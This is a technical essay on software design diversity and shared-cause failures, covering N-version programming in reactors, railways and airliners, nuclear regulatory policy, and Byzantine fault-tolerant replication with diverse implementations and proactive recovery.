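| People | One person's slip or misunderstanding | Mistakes that many programmers make, and errors in what every team receives |
| Language and compiler | A fault in one compiler, or a mistake that one language invites | A wrong algorithm or a misread requirement |
| Algorithm | The weak spots of one method, such as lost precision near 180 degrees | A wrong requirement or wrong input data |
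| Hardware | A design fault in one processor | Faults in a program that runs on all the processors |
| Specification | An omission, ambiguity or typing error in one document | Errors in the safety analysis behind all the documents |
| Physical quantity measured | A wrong limit or an unsuitable sensor for one quantity | A misunderstanding of the accident itself |

Functional diversity means measuring different quantities to reach the same safety decision. One protection system might shut a reactor down when the coolant gets too hot, and another when the pressure gets too high. Voas and colleagues also apply the term to programs that must use different algorithms, such as a linear and a binary search, but those programs still work on the same input.

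In the experiments that Bishop reviewed, the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared or how well they performed after acceptance testing. Programmers did make fewer faults in strict, highly structured languages such as Ada and Modula-2, and did worst in low-level assembler. In the covariance formula for two development processes, a required difference reduces joint failures only if it changes which inputs are hard, and most hard inputs are probably hard in any language.

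Programs written from separate specifications can disagree even when each follows its own specification correctly, if the specifications are not equivalent. Bishop therefore expected projects to use one good specification unless someone could prove that several were mathematically equivalent. Relatively formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities in the experiments.

Teams can also share a fault through their tests. When researchers repeated the testing of the PODS reactor programs, they found a fault common to the supposedly perfect final versions and traced it to an incorrect acceptance test.

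Functional diversity differs from the other kinds because the replicas receive different inputs. A temperature reading that triggers a fault in one program never reaches a program that reads only pressure. The two programs can still fail together, because both respond to the same event in the plant, and some events may be hard to recognise from either temperature or pressure.

### Voting to continue and comparing to stop

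Three replicas with a voter can keep running when one fails. A comparator between two replicas can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which replica is right, so it can only stop the system, which is enough wherever stopping is safe.

Suppose each version fails independently on 1,000 inputs in a million. Both members of a pair then fail on one input in a million, and exactly one of them fails on about 1,998. The pair lets through at most one wrong output per million inputs, but it stops about 1,998 times, twice as often as a single version would fail. A voting group of three keeps working on nearly all the inputs that stop the pair, and loses its correct majority on about three in a million. The pair is safer and cheaper than the group of three, but much less available.

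Bishop makes a similar comparison using the probability p that a version has no faults. The pair is at risk only if both versions are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)² if the versions are independent. The group of three is at risk if at least two are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), up to three times as high. If nine versions in ten are fault-free, the pair is at risk 1% of the time and the group of three 2.8% of the time.

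Swedish State Railways controlled points and signals in the Gothenburg area with two programs whose results were compared. If the results differed, the signals turned red, according to Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper. In 1981, Ericsson described a computer-controlled interlocking, the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Bishop lists this interlocking among the early industrial uses of diverse software.

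Railway signalling programs are easy to compare because most of their data are binary. A signal is on or off, so two correct programs won't differ through rounding. They may still differ when more than one output is correct. If two trains need the same stretch of track, either may go first, and each program may choose a different train. Voting on each signal separately does not solve this. If three programs each let a different train go, every train is held by two votes to one. Designers therefore have to make the programs agree on a consistent set of outputs at fixed points in the calculation, and each such point restricts how differently the teams can design their programs.

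Reactors can stop too, and near a limit it does no harm if one program shuts the reactor down slightly before the other would have. Canada's CANDU reactors have two diverse computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so either can stop the reactor alone, without a voter. In a draft guide quoted by Voas and colleagues, the Canadian regulator warned that using software in both systems could compromise their diversity. It proposed countering this with functional diversity, independent and diverse sensors, and timing diversity. Timing diversity would also have protected the Boeing 787's generators.

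### Airliners

An aircraft in flight has no red signal, so Airbus combined comparison with a supply of spares. On the A320, A330 and A340, as Torres-Pomales describes the design, each flight-control module contains a control computer and an independent monitoring computer. They work as follows:

1. The control computer calculates a command and sends it to the actuators.
2. The monitoring computer makes its own calculation, and the module checks whether the two agree within a set tolerance.
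3. If they do not, the module switches itself off.
4. The next module in a fixed order takes over. Only one module drives a given control surface at any time.

If a module fails, it stops safely and the aircraft keeps flying on the others. Airbus had separate teams write the control and monitoring software, and required different designs for the parts it considered most complex. Different manufacturers built the primary and secondary modules. According to Voas and colleagues, the A320's two types of computer have different microprocessors, architectures and functional specifications. Each type has a control program and a monitoring program, so the aircraft has four different software packages.

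The control and monitoring computers within a module can still share an error, because both of their specifications derive from one functional specification. If that document contains a mistake, both computers may calculate the same wrong command. The other type of computer might not contain the mistake, but it takes over only when the first module switches off, and matching commands do not trigger that.

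Boeing considered similar variety for the 777 and then reduced it. The first design had four channels of three computers each, with dissimilar hardware and with software in different programming languages. The final design has three identical channels, each containing three computers, called lanes, with dissimilar processors. All the software is in one language, with a different compiler for each processor. The channels exchange their proposed commands and use the middle value.

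The 777's arrangement protects against a design fault in one processor or one compiler. Torres-Pomales explains that Boeing made the processors dissimilar because they were the most complex hardware in the system and so the most likely to contain an undetected design fault. However, a mistake in the source code reaches all nine lanes, and taking the middle of three values doesn't correct it because all three are equally wrong. Boeing relied on careful development and checking of the program to prevent such mistakes, while Airbus had more programs written.

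Boeing's reliability requirement allowed for very few shared failures. The chance of dropping below the minimum working configuration had to be no more than one in ten billion, counting common-mode faults as well as random ones. If one channel fails with probability one in 100,000, three independent channels would all fail with probability one in a million billion, far below the limit. But if one in 100,000 of a channel's failures came from a cause that struck all three, that cause alone would raise the probability to the limit.

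In guidance quoted by Voas and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration said that the degree of dissimilarity between programs, and hence the protection it gives, is "not usually measurable". Manufacturers could use several versions as additional protection, but only after they had met the verification objectives that applied to the software anyway. The agency also noted that comparing versions can make an aircraft more likely to lose a function, because a comparator sometimes reacts to a brief, harmless difference and switches off working equipment.

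### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA gave the Space Shuttle four computers that ran identical software during launch and landing, and a fifth that ran a separately written program. The four computers guarded against hardware failures, while the fifth guarded against a fault in their shared software. The fifth could handle only the tasks essential to getting the Shuttle into orbit and back, and the crew had to switch to it by hand.

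On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Space Shuttle's planned first launch, the backup computer could not synchronise with the four primary computers. John Garman, a NASA software manager, explained the cause later that year in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. When technicians switched on the first primary computer, its program had to set a start time for its repeating cycle of tasks. A software change had left what Garman put at a one in 67 chance that the program would choose the wrong time. It did so on this occasion, which put some tasks a cycle out of step with others.

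The other three primary computers took their timing from the first, so all four agreed, and comparing them revealed nothing. The backup synchronized itself with the primary computers by monitoring their data, but it ignored some of the data because they arrived at unexpected times. NASA restarted the computers and launched the Shuttle two days later.

A separately written program had exposed a fault that four copies of the same program could not. But the incident also counts against adding versions, because the symptom was a failure to synchronise with the backup, which could not have happened on a Shuttle without one. The backup was also not fully independent, because it needed well-timed data from the computers it was meant to replace.

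### How the US nuclear regulator treats software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long assumed that software can fail in every channel at once. In its 1993 position, which Voas and colleagues quote, it called software design errors "credible common-mode failures". For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, an applicant had to assume that such a failure also occurred and show that the plant could withstand both. If the failure could disable a safety function, the NRC required a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would provide adequate protection.

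An applicant therefore could not satisfy the regulator by multiplying the failure rates of four channels to get a tiny combined rate. The analysis started by assuming that all four had failed, because the consequences of such a failure are easier to study than its likelihood. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its reviewers use, still treats that likelihood as something that traditional design analysis cannot predict.

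The policy became more flexible in 2023. According to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*, a page on the agency's website, its staff had asked the commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk to justify how much diversity a system needs. The commissioners agreed, with edits. The resulting policy, which is the one in force in 2026, has four points:

1. The applicant assesses the whole plant's layers of defence and their diversity, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
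2. The applicant analyses each supposed common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The applicant shows that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure adds no significant risk. If neither is possible, the plant must have a diverse means of coping.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause, unless another approach is equally safe.

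The diverse means can be an operator with enough time to act, or ordinary equipment of sufficient quality, instead of a second set of programs. The applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable it.

An applicant can also rule out a common-cause failure in advance, through either diversity or testing. For diversity, each part of the system must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts may not share a power supply, memory or communication module whose failure could defeat the function, or a maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all. Testing must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for very simple devices. A device that reads two 16-bit sensor values has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a tester running a million tests a second would cover in 72 minutes. At the same rate, covering every sequence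 of just two such inputs would take about 585,000 years.

The NRC also warns its reviewers that an unwanted action can be worse than no action. For example, a shared fault might start only part of the emergency cooling while the display shows that all of it has started. Operators may need longer to resolve this than if none of it had started.

Since 2023, an applicant may submit numerical estimates, but they must include common-cause failures, which are the hardest part to quantify. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, attribute the difficulty partly to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. An earlier NRC-sponsored report proposed a method for scoring a system's diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, and the NRC says it should not be the only basis for claiming adequate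 diversity.

The rules may loosen further. The agency proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). In November it published draft guidance to encourage digital upgrades. The main change, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), is the removal of wording that seemed to stop plants from replacing a reactor protection system under the rule for changes that need no prior approval. Plants would still have to address common-cause failure in software, and the draft refers them to qualitative assessment, a review of a system's design features, development quality and operating record. Under the 2024 guidance, this assessment is enough by itself only for systems of lower safety significance, which do not include reactor protection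 systems. Letting plants rely on it for those systems would be a considerable relaxation. The comment period runs into late December.

### A wrong number in every channel

The hardest case for all these designs is an error in the specification, such as the wrong trip temperature that Voas and colleagues imagine. Suppose a reactor's coolant must not exceed 330 °C, but the specification sets the trip at 350 °C. Every program that follows the specification will then trip the reactor at 350 °C, whatever its language, algorithm or processor, and neither a voter nor a comparator will detect the error.

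A second specification helps if someone mistyped the trip limit in the first. One program then trips at 330 and the other at 350, and a pair that stops on any disagreement shuts the reactor down at 330. A voting group of three could still fail if two of its programs were written from the wrong specification, because they would outvote the third. A second specification doesn't help if the mistake was in the safety analysis, because both specifications then contain 350.

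A system that measures pressure has its own limit, so it can shut the reactor down at the right time even if the temperature limit is wrong. This works only if the accident raises the pressure enough and the engineers did not derive both limits from the same faulty model of the reactor. Operators with separate displays might also notice the heat, if their procedures give the correct limit and they have time to act. US design criteria call for functional diversity, or for diversity in components and principles of operation, "to the extent practical".

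Bishop therefore suggested that, wherever possible, designers use several systems that protect the plant in different ways rather than several programs that do the same job. Railway interlocking offers no real option for such functional diversity, but its requirements are well established, so Bishop considered N-version programming a viable choice there.

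## The Byzantine fault limit when replicas share a weakness

The American reactor regulator starts by assuming that software can fail in every channel at once. Protocols for Byzantine-tolerant services start from a limit instead: no more than f replicas are ever faulty at the same time. With n = 3f + 1 replicas, Castro and Liskov guarantee that such a service is safe and live. Safe means that it behaves like a single server carrying out one request after another. Live means that clients eventually get replies, as long as message delays do not keep growing. The number 3f + 1 comes from three steps:

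1. Up to f replicas may never answer, so the service has to go ahead once it has heard from n − f.
2. The silent replicas may be correct but slow, in which case f of those that answered may be faulty.
3. The correct answers, of which there are then at least n − 2f, must outnumber the f faulty ones. So n − 2f > f, and n must be greater than 3f.

A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be correct.

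The service is guaranteed to work if at most f replicas are faulty. The proof does not establish how likely that is, and it gives no guarantee if more than f are faulty.

Recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee also requires independent failures. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) lists independence among the assumptions of classical Byzantine fault tolerance, while *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) holds that the guarantees rest only on a bound on the number of faulty replicas and on overlaps between groups of replicas. The proof supports *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, since none of its three steps depends on why a replica is faulty. Castro and Liskov do assume independent failures, but they do so to make it plausible that the number of faulty replicas will stay at or below f.

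Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that the number of faulty replicas stays within a limit, which is hard to believe when someone is attacking identical replicas. The limit is one faulty replica out of four, or 33 out of 100, but in either case a single exploit makes all of them faulty. The attacker can then send the client any result, with as many matching replies as the client requires. *PatchyBFT* (2026) gives this as the reason for diversifying the replicas.

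### From a count to a probability

In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue that protocol designers should attach probabilities to the fault limit. They calculate that if each replica independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, Castro and Liskov's protocol is safe and live with probability 99.94% on four replicas and 99.997% on seven.

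Their analysis also shows that services with the same fault limit can differ greatly in safety. Four replicas and five replicas both have a limit of f = 1, but with five, the service acts only when four agree. Any two groups of four share at least three replicas, so two faulty ones cannot make the service contradict itself, although they can stop it. The fifth replica makes a safety violation up to 60 times less likely, and five replicas are safer even than seven, but the fifth also makes the service about 1.67 times as likely to stall.

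Frank and colleagues point out that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. For example, the messaging app Signal's key-recovery service relies on trusted hardware from chip makers such as Intel, and a flaw in that hardware would put every server using it at risk. Their figures still assume that faults are independent, and they call modelling correlated failures an open challenge.

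The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how much the assumption of independent faults matters. In the table, each replica's fault probability is still 1%, but a tenth of that probability comes from a cause that affects every replica.

| Replicas | Limit f | Chance of exceeding f, independent faults | Chance of exceeding f, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 592 in a million | 1,480 in a million |
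| 7 | 2 | 34 in a million | 1,025 in a million |
| 10 | 3 | 2 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

Going from four replicas to ten cuts the risk of exceeding the fault limit about 300-fold if faults are independent, but by only a third if a tenth of the faults are shared.

### Sets instead of counts

A designer who knows which replicas share a weakness can build that into the protocol. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, replaced the number f with a list of fail-prone sets. Each set is a group of replicas that might all be faulty at once, and the designer assumes that in any run, one set on the list contains all the faulty replicas. The usual limit is the special case where the list contains every group of f replicas.

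The rule n > 3f then becomes the condition that no three fail-prone sets together contain all the replicas. To see why, suppose that three fail-prone sets A, B and C do contain them all.

1. Everyone in A might be silent, so the replicas outside A must be able to act without them. Likewise, the replicas outside B must be able to act without B.
2. A replica that belongs to both of these acting groups is outside A and outside B, so it must be in C.
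3. If C is the faulty set, its members can tell one group that a customer's money went to Alice and the other that it went to Bob. No correct replica belongs to both groups, so while messages between them are delayed, both payments can go through.

If no three fail-prone sets together cover the system, this cannot happen. The service can treat the replicas outside any one fail-prone set as a quorum, a group that can act for the whole system. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) explains that these quorums are enough for a working system. Any two of them share at least one correct replica, whichever fail-prone set is faulty.

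In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer found the same condition for multiparty computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. If cheaters can lie, no three sets of possible cheaters may together include every party. If cheaters follow the protocol and only pool what they learn, it is enough that no two sets together include every party.

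The condition also depends on the service. For stored data, Malkhi and Reiter require that no three of the sets of replicas that might fail together cover the whole system, provided clients sign what they write. A faulty replica can then withhold a value but cannot forge one. Without signatures, no four of these sets may cover the system, which means n > 4f if any f of the n replicas can fail.

### Seven replicas

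With seven replicas, the ordinary limit is f = 2. Suppose all the replicas running one implementation may fail together, each exploit works on only one implementation, and nothing else goes wrong. The fail-prone sets are then the groups of replicas that run the same implementation.

| Replicas per implementation | Do three groups cover all seven? | Does the largest group fit f = 2? |
|---|---|---|
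| 7 | Yes, one is enough | No |
| 3, 2, 2 | Yes | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | No | Yes |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | No | No |

Three implementations are too few, however the designer divides the replicas, because the three groups together make up the whole system. With four implementations, and seven replicas split 2, 2, 2 and 1, any three groups leave out at least one replica. No group has more than two replicas, so an ordinary protocol with f = 2 also works, and it does not need a record of which implementation each replica runs.

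Seven replicas split 4, 1, 1, 1 satisfy the set condition but exceed the ordinary limit. They can survive an exploit against the group of four only if the protocol lets the other three act as a quorum. An ordinary protocol requires a quorum of five.

Malkhi and Reiter treat each such group as a single large replica, so every system with four implementations counts as four replicas with a fault limit of one. A service with one replica per implementation would survive the same exploit. In the 2, 2, 2, 1 system, the three extra replicas let the service survive any two unrelated faults instead of one, but they don't help against a second exploit.

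A system that tolerates two faulty replicas may not survive an exploit and a broken machine at the same time if two of its replicas share an implementation. The exploit can compromise both, and the broken machine makes a third fault. A designer who wants to survive both events could run ten replicas, which tolerate three faults, with two on each of five implementations. Seven replicas on seven different implementations would also work, if the designer could find that many.

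*Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) combines the two kinds of fault more generally. It groups replicas by a shared attribute, which could be their implementation. A fail-prone set may contain every replica in fewer than a third of the groups, plus fewer than a sixth of the replicas in each of the other groups. For any three such sets, there is at least one group that none of them fully contains. Together they contain less than half of that group's replicas, so they never cover the whole system.

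If 100 replicas are split evenly across ten implementations, the service could survive losing three whole implementations and one replica from each of the other seven. That is 37 replicas, although the ordinary limit is 33. The service can exceed the limit because it doesn't have to survive every possible loss of 37 replicas.

### Cores and survivor sets

Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, describe the same information in terms of the replicas that keep working. A core is a minimal group of replicas with a negligible chance of all failing, so removing any member makes that chance non-negligible for the rest. A survivor set is a minimal group that includes at least one member of every core. In every run, at least one survivor set consists entirely of correct replicas, and the replicas outside a survivor set form a fail-prone set. In these terms,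 the three-set condition requires that however the replicas are divided into three parts, at least one part contains a core.

One of their examples has five replicas, a to e. Any two of a, b and c may be faulty together, or d alone, or e alone. Five replicas are enough, with a protocol that uses these sets, because no three of the sets cover all five replicas. A pair plus d and e leaves out one of a, b and c, and two pairs plus either d or e leave out the other. A designer who considered only the maximum number of faulty replicas, which is two, would conclude that the service needs seven.

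Junqueira and Marzullo note that finding a smallest core from failure probabilities is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large system. They suggest a simpler model in which each replica has a colour. Replicas of the same colour tend to fail together, and different colours fail independently. The designer adds replicas of new colours until the product of the colours' failure probabilities is small enough. If each colour fails with probability 1% and the target is one in 100,000, the designer needs three colours. This method applies the product rule to colours instead of replicas, and it is just as unreliable if two colours share a weakness.

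### Attackers and random faults

Which replicas belong in the same set depends on which threat the designer is guarding against. A power cut disables all the machines in a room, an exploit affects every machine running the same software, and a stolen administrator password exposes every machine that administrator runs. Castro and Liskov wanted each replica to have different service code, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator, so that failures would stay independent under attack.

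Splitting replicas among more implementations can fail to help if two of the implementations share an overlooked weakness. Suppose that, in the 2, 2, 2, 1 system, one person administers both replicas of one implementation and the only replica of the fourth. Whoever steals that person's password controls three replicas. The possible joint failures now include groups of three, two and two, which together include all seven replicas, as they did with three implementations.

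Past failures, or a lack of them, are a poor guide to such risks, because testers measure correlation on the inputs that arrive in ordinary use. An average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million. An ordinary user would rarely send one of these, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. Attackers also have a reason to look for such inputs, since a weakness shared by several replicas is more useful to them than a weakness in one.

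In the 2, 2, 2, 1 system, an attacker needs two exploits to exceed the limit. It is difficult to say how much harder this makes the attack, because someone who has broken one implementation may have learned where to look for flaws in the next.

An attacker can learn from the protocol which replicas to target. Malkhi and Reiter observed that clients who know the fail-prone sets also know which combinations of faults the system was not designed to survive. They designed quorums that keep the sets secret, which requires at least 5f replicas, or ten for f = 2. They did not claim that the secrecy was secure in any formal sense.

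Diversity can make confidential data less safe. Castro and Liskov's protocol does not stop a faulty replica from leaking what it stores, so an attacker can read the data by breaking into any one replica. If four replicas run four different implementations, the attacker has four programs to search for a vulnerability instead of one.

### Estimating shared failures

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 calculate how likely agreement is to fail, but their probabilities describe different events. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) calculates the chance that replicas reach a decision from the reliability of each replica and network link. For a series of decisions, it assumes that each succeeds or fails independently. This assumption suits temporary faults better than attacks, because a compromised replica usually stays compromised. *QScale* (2025) reduces the number of messages by consulting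 random samples of replicas, and it calculates the chance of an unlucky sample. That chance shrinks rapidly as the system grows, but the calculation takes the number of faulty replicas as given, so it gives no protection if one exploit makes them all faulty.

*Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) includes a shared cause of failure, though for two replicas whose outputs are compared, not for a full agreement protocol. With probability θ, any fault is common to both replicas, and otherwise their faults are independent. The comparison misses an error only when both outputs are wrong in the same way. Suppose each replica fails one time in a thousand, in any of a thousand equally likely ways. Independent replicas then give matching wrong outputs about once in a billion runs, but if θ is 1%, this rises to about once in 100,000.

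Other proposals concern groups of AI models that vote on whether to approve an action. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) estimates how much voting weight could back a single wrong answer, instead of counting faulty voters, because honest models can all make the same mistake. It treats different providers or prompts as a reason to suspect independence, not proof of it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* chooses voters partly by how strongly each pair's failures are correlated, and assumes a high correlation between models from the same family unless test data justify a lower figure.

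That is a sensible default, but pairwise figures don't measure how often a larger quorum fails together. The test data also have to resemble the cases that matter, and an attacker can submit a request unlike anything in those data.

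## Running different implementations as one Byzantine-tolerant service

A service with four different implementations can survive an exploit against any one of them, but only if the four can work together. This is difficult because different products often give different answers even when all are correct.

Castro and Liskov's protocol is a form of state-machine replication. All replicas start in the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order, so correct replicas should give the same replies and reach the same new state. Clients rely on matching replies, so if two correct replicas reply differently, a client cannot tell this apart from a fault.

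File servers show how easily this happens. Many use the Network File System (NFS) protocol, which lets a client computer read and write files on a server. Two servers can follow the protocol correctly and still differ in several ways:

- Each server makes up its own file handles, the identifiers that clients use to refer to files.
- Each server uses its own clock to record when a file last changed.
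- Servers may list the files in a directory in different orders.
- Servers with different disks run out of space at different times.

A voter could ignore a small difference between two clocks, but not different file handles, because the client has to send the handle back with its next request and only the issuing server can interpret it. A damaged replica also cannot simply copy another's disk, because the servers store files in different internal formats.

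### BASE: one specification for several products

In *BASE* (2003), Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov describe a way to hide these differences, which they had first presented in 2001. It has four parts:

1. **A common specification.** The designers describe the service as its clients see it, precisely enough that every request has only one correct result. They treat each product as a black box. For the file service, the state is a numbered array of files, directories and links. A file's identifier combines its position in the array with a count of how often that position has been used. Directory listings are alphabetical, and the disk is full when the files reach an agreed total size, which must be small enough to fit on every replica's real disk.
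2. **A wrapper around each product.** The wrapper translates the common identifier in a request into the product's own file handle and passes the request on. It then translates the reply back and sorts any directory listing.
3. **Conversion functions.** One function reads the product's concrete state, such as the files on its disk, and expresses it in the common, abstract form. The other writes abstract state back into the product.
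4. **Repair.** Replicas regularly save checkpoints of the abstract state, for example after every 128 requests. A damaged replica compares cryptographic hashes of its own objects with those of the others, fetches only the objects that differ, and converts them to its own format. A replica running Linux can therefore help to repair one running Solaris.

Wrappers cannot hide modification times, because clients need to know when a file changed. The replicas therefore have to agree on a time for each change. The primary replica proposes the time, and the others check that it is close to their own clocks and later than the previous one. Without the check that each time is later than the last, a faulty primary could propose the same time repeatedly. Clients would then conclude that a file had not changed and keep using outdated copies.

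The abstract state leaves out everything that clients cannot see, including some kinds of damage. If a file server has a memory leak, for example, its files may all be correct while the program runs out of memory. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend restarting the product with an empty state and filling it from the abstract state. Their prototype restarted the file server on its existing disk instead, so some internal damage could have survived.

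### What the wrappers cost

Castro and colleagues tested the file service with four replicas, enough to tolerate one fault. Their benchmark copies, reads and compiles source code to simulate a programmer's work.

| File service | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| One Linux server | 338 |
| Four Linux replicas | 428 |
| Four Linux replicas, restarted periodically | 448 |
| Four replicas on Linux, FreeBSD, Solaris and OpenBSD | 1,662 |
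| The same four systems, restarted periodically | 1,951 |

They say in their conclusion that the service performs within 32% of the standard file servers it reuses. They measured this with four copies of Linux, which would all share any fault in Linux. With four different systems, the service took almost five times as long as a single Linux server. This comparison is too harsh on the service, because the Linux server gained some of its speed by replying before its data were safely on disk, which the NFS protocol forbids.

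Solaris is a fairer basis for comparison. The service needs three of its four replicas to complete a request, so it should run at about the speed of the third-fastest, which is Solaris. Solaris alone took 1,009 seconds, and the diverse service took 65% longer, partly because OpenBSD, the slowest replica, kept falling behind and fetching state from the others, which slowed them down.

Castro and colleagues measured code size by counting semicolons, which ignores comments and blank lines. The new code, consisting of the wrapper and conversion functions, had 1,105, compared with 17,735 in the parts of the Linux kernel that deal directly with the file system. All four operating systems could use the same wrapper because they all support NFS. This saves work, but a fault in the wrapper affects every replica, as does a fault in the replication library underneath. *PatchyBFT* makes the same objection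 about the library, because BASE allows different services but leaves the agreement protocol without diversity.

A second test used replicated servers for Thor, an object-oriented database. The new code had 658 semicolons, compared with 37,055 in Thor itself, and the replicated database took between 29% and 45% longer on four benchmark tasks. The test showed that the wrappers could handle a program whose copies behave differently, for example by keeping different pages in memory. It did not test design diversity, because all four replicas ran the same server program.

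Thor's conversion functions needed data that clients cannot read through the normal interface, such as the record of recent transactions. Castro and colleagues could get this data because they had the source code and could use Thor's internal functions, but the buyer of a closed commercial database could not. Concurrency is another obstacle, because databases often process several requests at once and two replicas may finish conflicting requests in different orders. The wrappers avoided this by passing on data-changing requests one at a time, which is safe but can be slow. If the products behave very differently, the wrappers also have to implement more of the service themselves, and in the worst case they become another implementation with its own faults.

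Castro and colleagues call their approach opportunistic N-version programming because it uses versions that companies have already written. They list file systems, operating systems, relational databases and web servers as services with at least four separately developed implementations. Each vendor spreads its costs over many customers, so the buyer pays for the wrappers instead of N development teams. Castro and colleagues also expected competition to keep the products independent. It may give vendors a reason to write their own code, but it does not stop their programmers from finding the same parts of a problem hard.

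### Restarting replicas from a clean state

Staying within a fault limit is hard for a service that runs for years. An attacker who breaks into one replica this year and another next year exceeds a limit of one, unless someone notices the first break-in. Periodic recovery, also called proactive recovery, addresses this by restarting each replica in turn, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. A restarted replica checks its state against the others and replaces any incorrect parts.

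The limit f now applies to the window from the moment a replica becomes faulty until it has recovered, instead of to the whole life of the service. In the smaller file benchmark, one of the four Linux replicas restarted every 80 seconds, which gave a window of about six minutes. The service could survive any number of faults over its life, as long as no two replicas were faulty within the same six minutes.

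The amount of data limits how short the window can be. In that benchmark, the slowest recovery took 49 seconds, including 30 seconds for a simulated reboot. With about five times as much data, it took 173 seconds, mostly spent checking and fetching files. The window was then 17 minutes.

Restarts alone do little against an attacker who has a working exploit. Suppose the exploit takes ten seconds per replica and all four replicas run the same code. The attacker controls the whole service in 40 seconds, well within a six-minute window, and can break into each replica again as soon as it restarts, because restarting doesn't remove the vulnerability.

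Different code alone does not solve the problem either. It forces the attacker to develop f + 1 attacks instead of one, but an attacker with years to spare can do that, as Platania, Obenshain and colleagues explain in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*. They therefore combine different code with restarts, so that each replica restarts with code the attacker has not seen.

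### A different program at each restart

A computer can automatically produce new variants of an existing file server far more often than a company could write new servers. *Proactive obfuscation* (Roeder and Schneider, 2010) describes periodically restarting servers with new variants, generated by a program that changes the executable code without changing what it does. Roeder and Schneider used this method to build a firewall and a storage service.

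This can work because many attacks depend on accidental details of a program. Pucella and Schneider, in *Independence From Obfuscation*, point to its memory layout and exact sequence of instructions. For example, an attacker may overwrite a stored address so that the program jumps to a useful piece of its own code. If that piece is at a different address in another replica, the same attack will probably fail there.

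Platania and colleagues applied the idea to Prime, a Byzantine-tolerant protocol that keeps working at a reasonable speed even when the replica in charge tries to slow it down. A compiler rearranges the program's use of memory, replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and inserts instructions that do nothing. A 64-bit random number determines the choices. Each recovery proceeds as follows:

1. A scheduler on a separate, isolated network switches a server's power off and on again.
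2. The server starts from a read-only disc that holds a clean operating system, the compiler, and Prime in a partly compiled form.
3. The compiler produces a new variant of Prime.
4. The replica creates new signing keys. A security chip vouches for them, and the other replicas stop accepting the old ones. Otherwise an attacker who had stolen the old keys could keep impersonating the replica.
5. The replica checks its stored data against the others' and fetches a clean copy if necessary.

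A replica cannot take part in the service while it recovers. With the usual 3f + 1 replicas, the service may have to stop if f replicas are already compromised when a healthy one restarts. Platania and colleagues avoid this by using 3f + 2k + 1 replicas, where k is the number that may be restarting, crashed or cut off at once. For f = 1 and k = 1, this requires six replicas instead of four.

Large databases also take hours to recover. With seven replicas, reading a terabyte of data took 2 hours and 24 minutes, and fetching a clean copy took another 6 hours and 17 minutes. Since one replica must finish recovering before the next restarts, such a service can restart at most two replicas a day.

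Platania and colleagues offer a formula for deciding whether this is often enough. Let c be the probability that a replica without restarts stays uncompromised for a year, and let r be the number of restarts per day across the whole system. The probability that a replica survives one interval between restarts is then

p = c^(1/(365r)).

A replica that has run for j intervals since its last restart is still correct with probability p^j. The formula calculates the probability that at most f replicas are compromised at the end of each interval, then multiplies these probabilities over the life of the system.

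Suppose a system has seven replicas, tolerates two faulty ones at a time, and restarts one replica a day. If c, the probability that a replica stays correct for a year, is 0.61, the system has a 95% chance of lasting 30 years. Without restarts, it would have a 56% chance of exceeding the limit of two within the first year. Platania and colleagues report that with one restart a day, a c of only 0.54 is required for the 95% chance, but their formula as printed gives about 90% for that value. An administrator has to estimate c from security alerts and bug reports, so the accuracy of the 95% figure depends on that estimate.

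The formula also assumes that replicas are compromised independently, which randomisation cannot guarantee. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds an attack that works on every variant. The chance of avoiding such an attack for 30 years is then 74%, which lowers the system's chance of survival from 95% to about 70%. More frequent restarts would not help, because each new variant would have the same weakness.

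### What randomisation leaves unchanged

The compiler preserves the program's behavior, including its errors. If a program had the cosine fault from Knight and Leveson's experiment, every variant of it would have that fault too.

The same is true of security flaws in a program's logic. *PatchyBFT* describes a previously unpublished bug in Themis, an implementation of Castro and Liskov's protocol. Themis did not properly check who had sent a message, so a faulty replica could impersonate others, and an attacker could exploit this without knowing any memory addresses. Platania and colleagues give SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, as another example of an attack that neither randomisation nor recovery prevents. Neither measure stops an attacker from flooding the service with traffic.

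An attack can make the service unavailable even when randomisation stops the attacker from taking control of it. A jump to the wrong address may crash the program, and if the attacker sends the same input to every replica, they may all crash.

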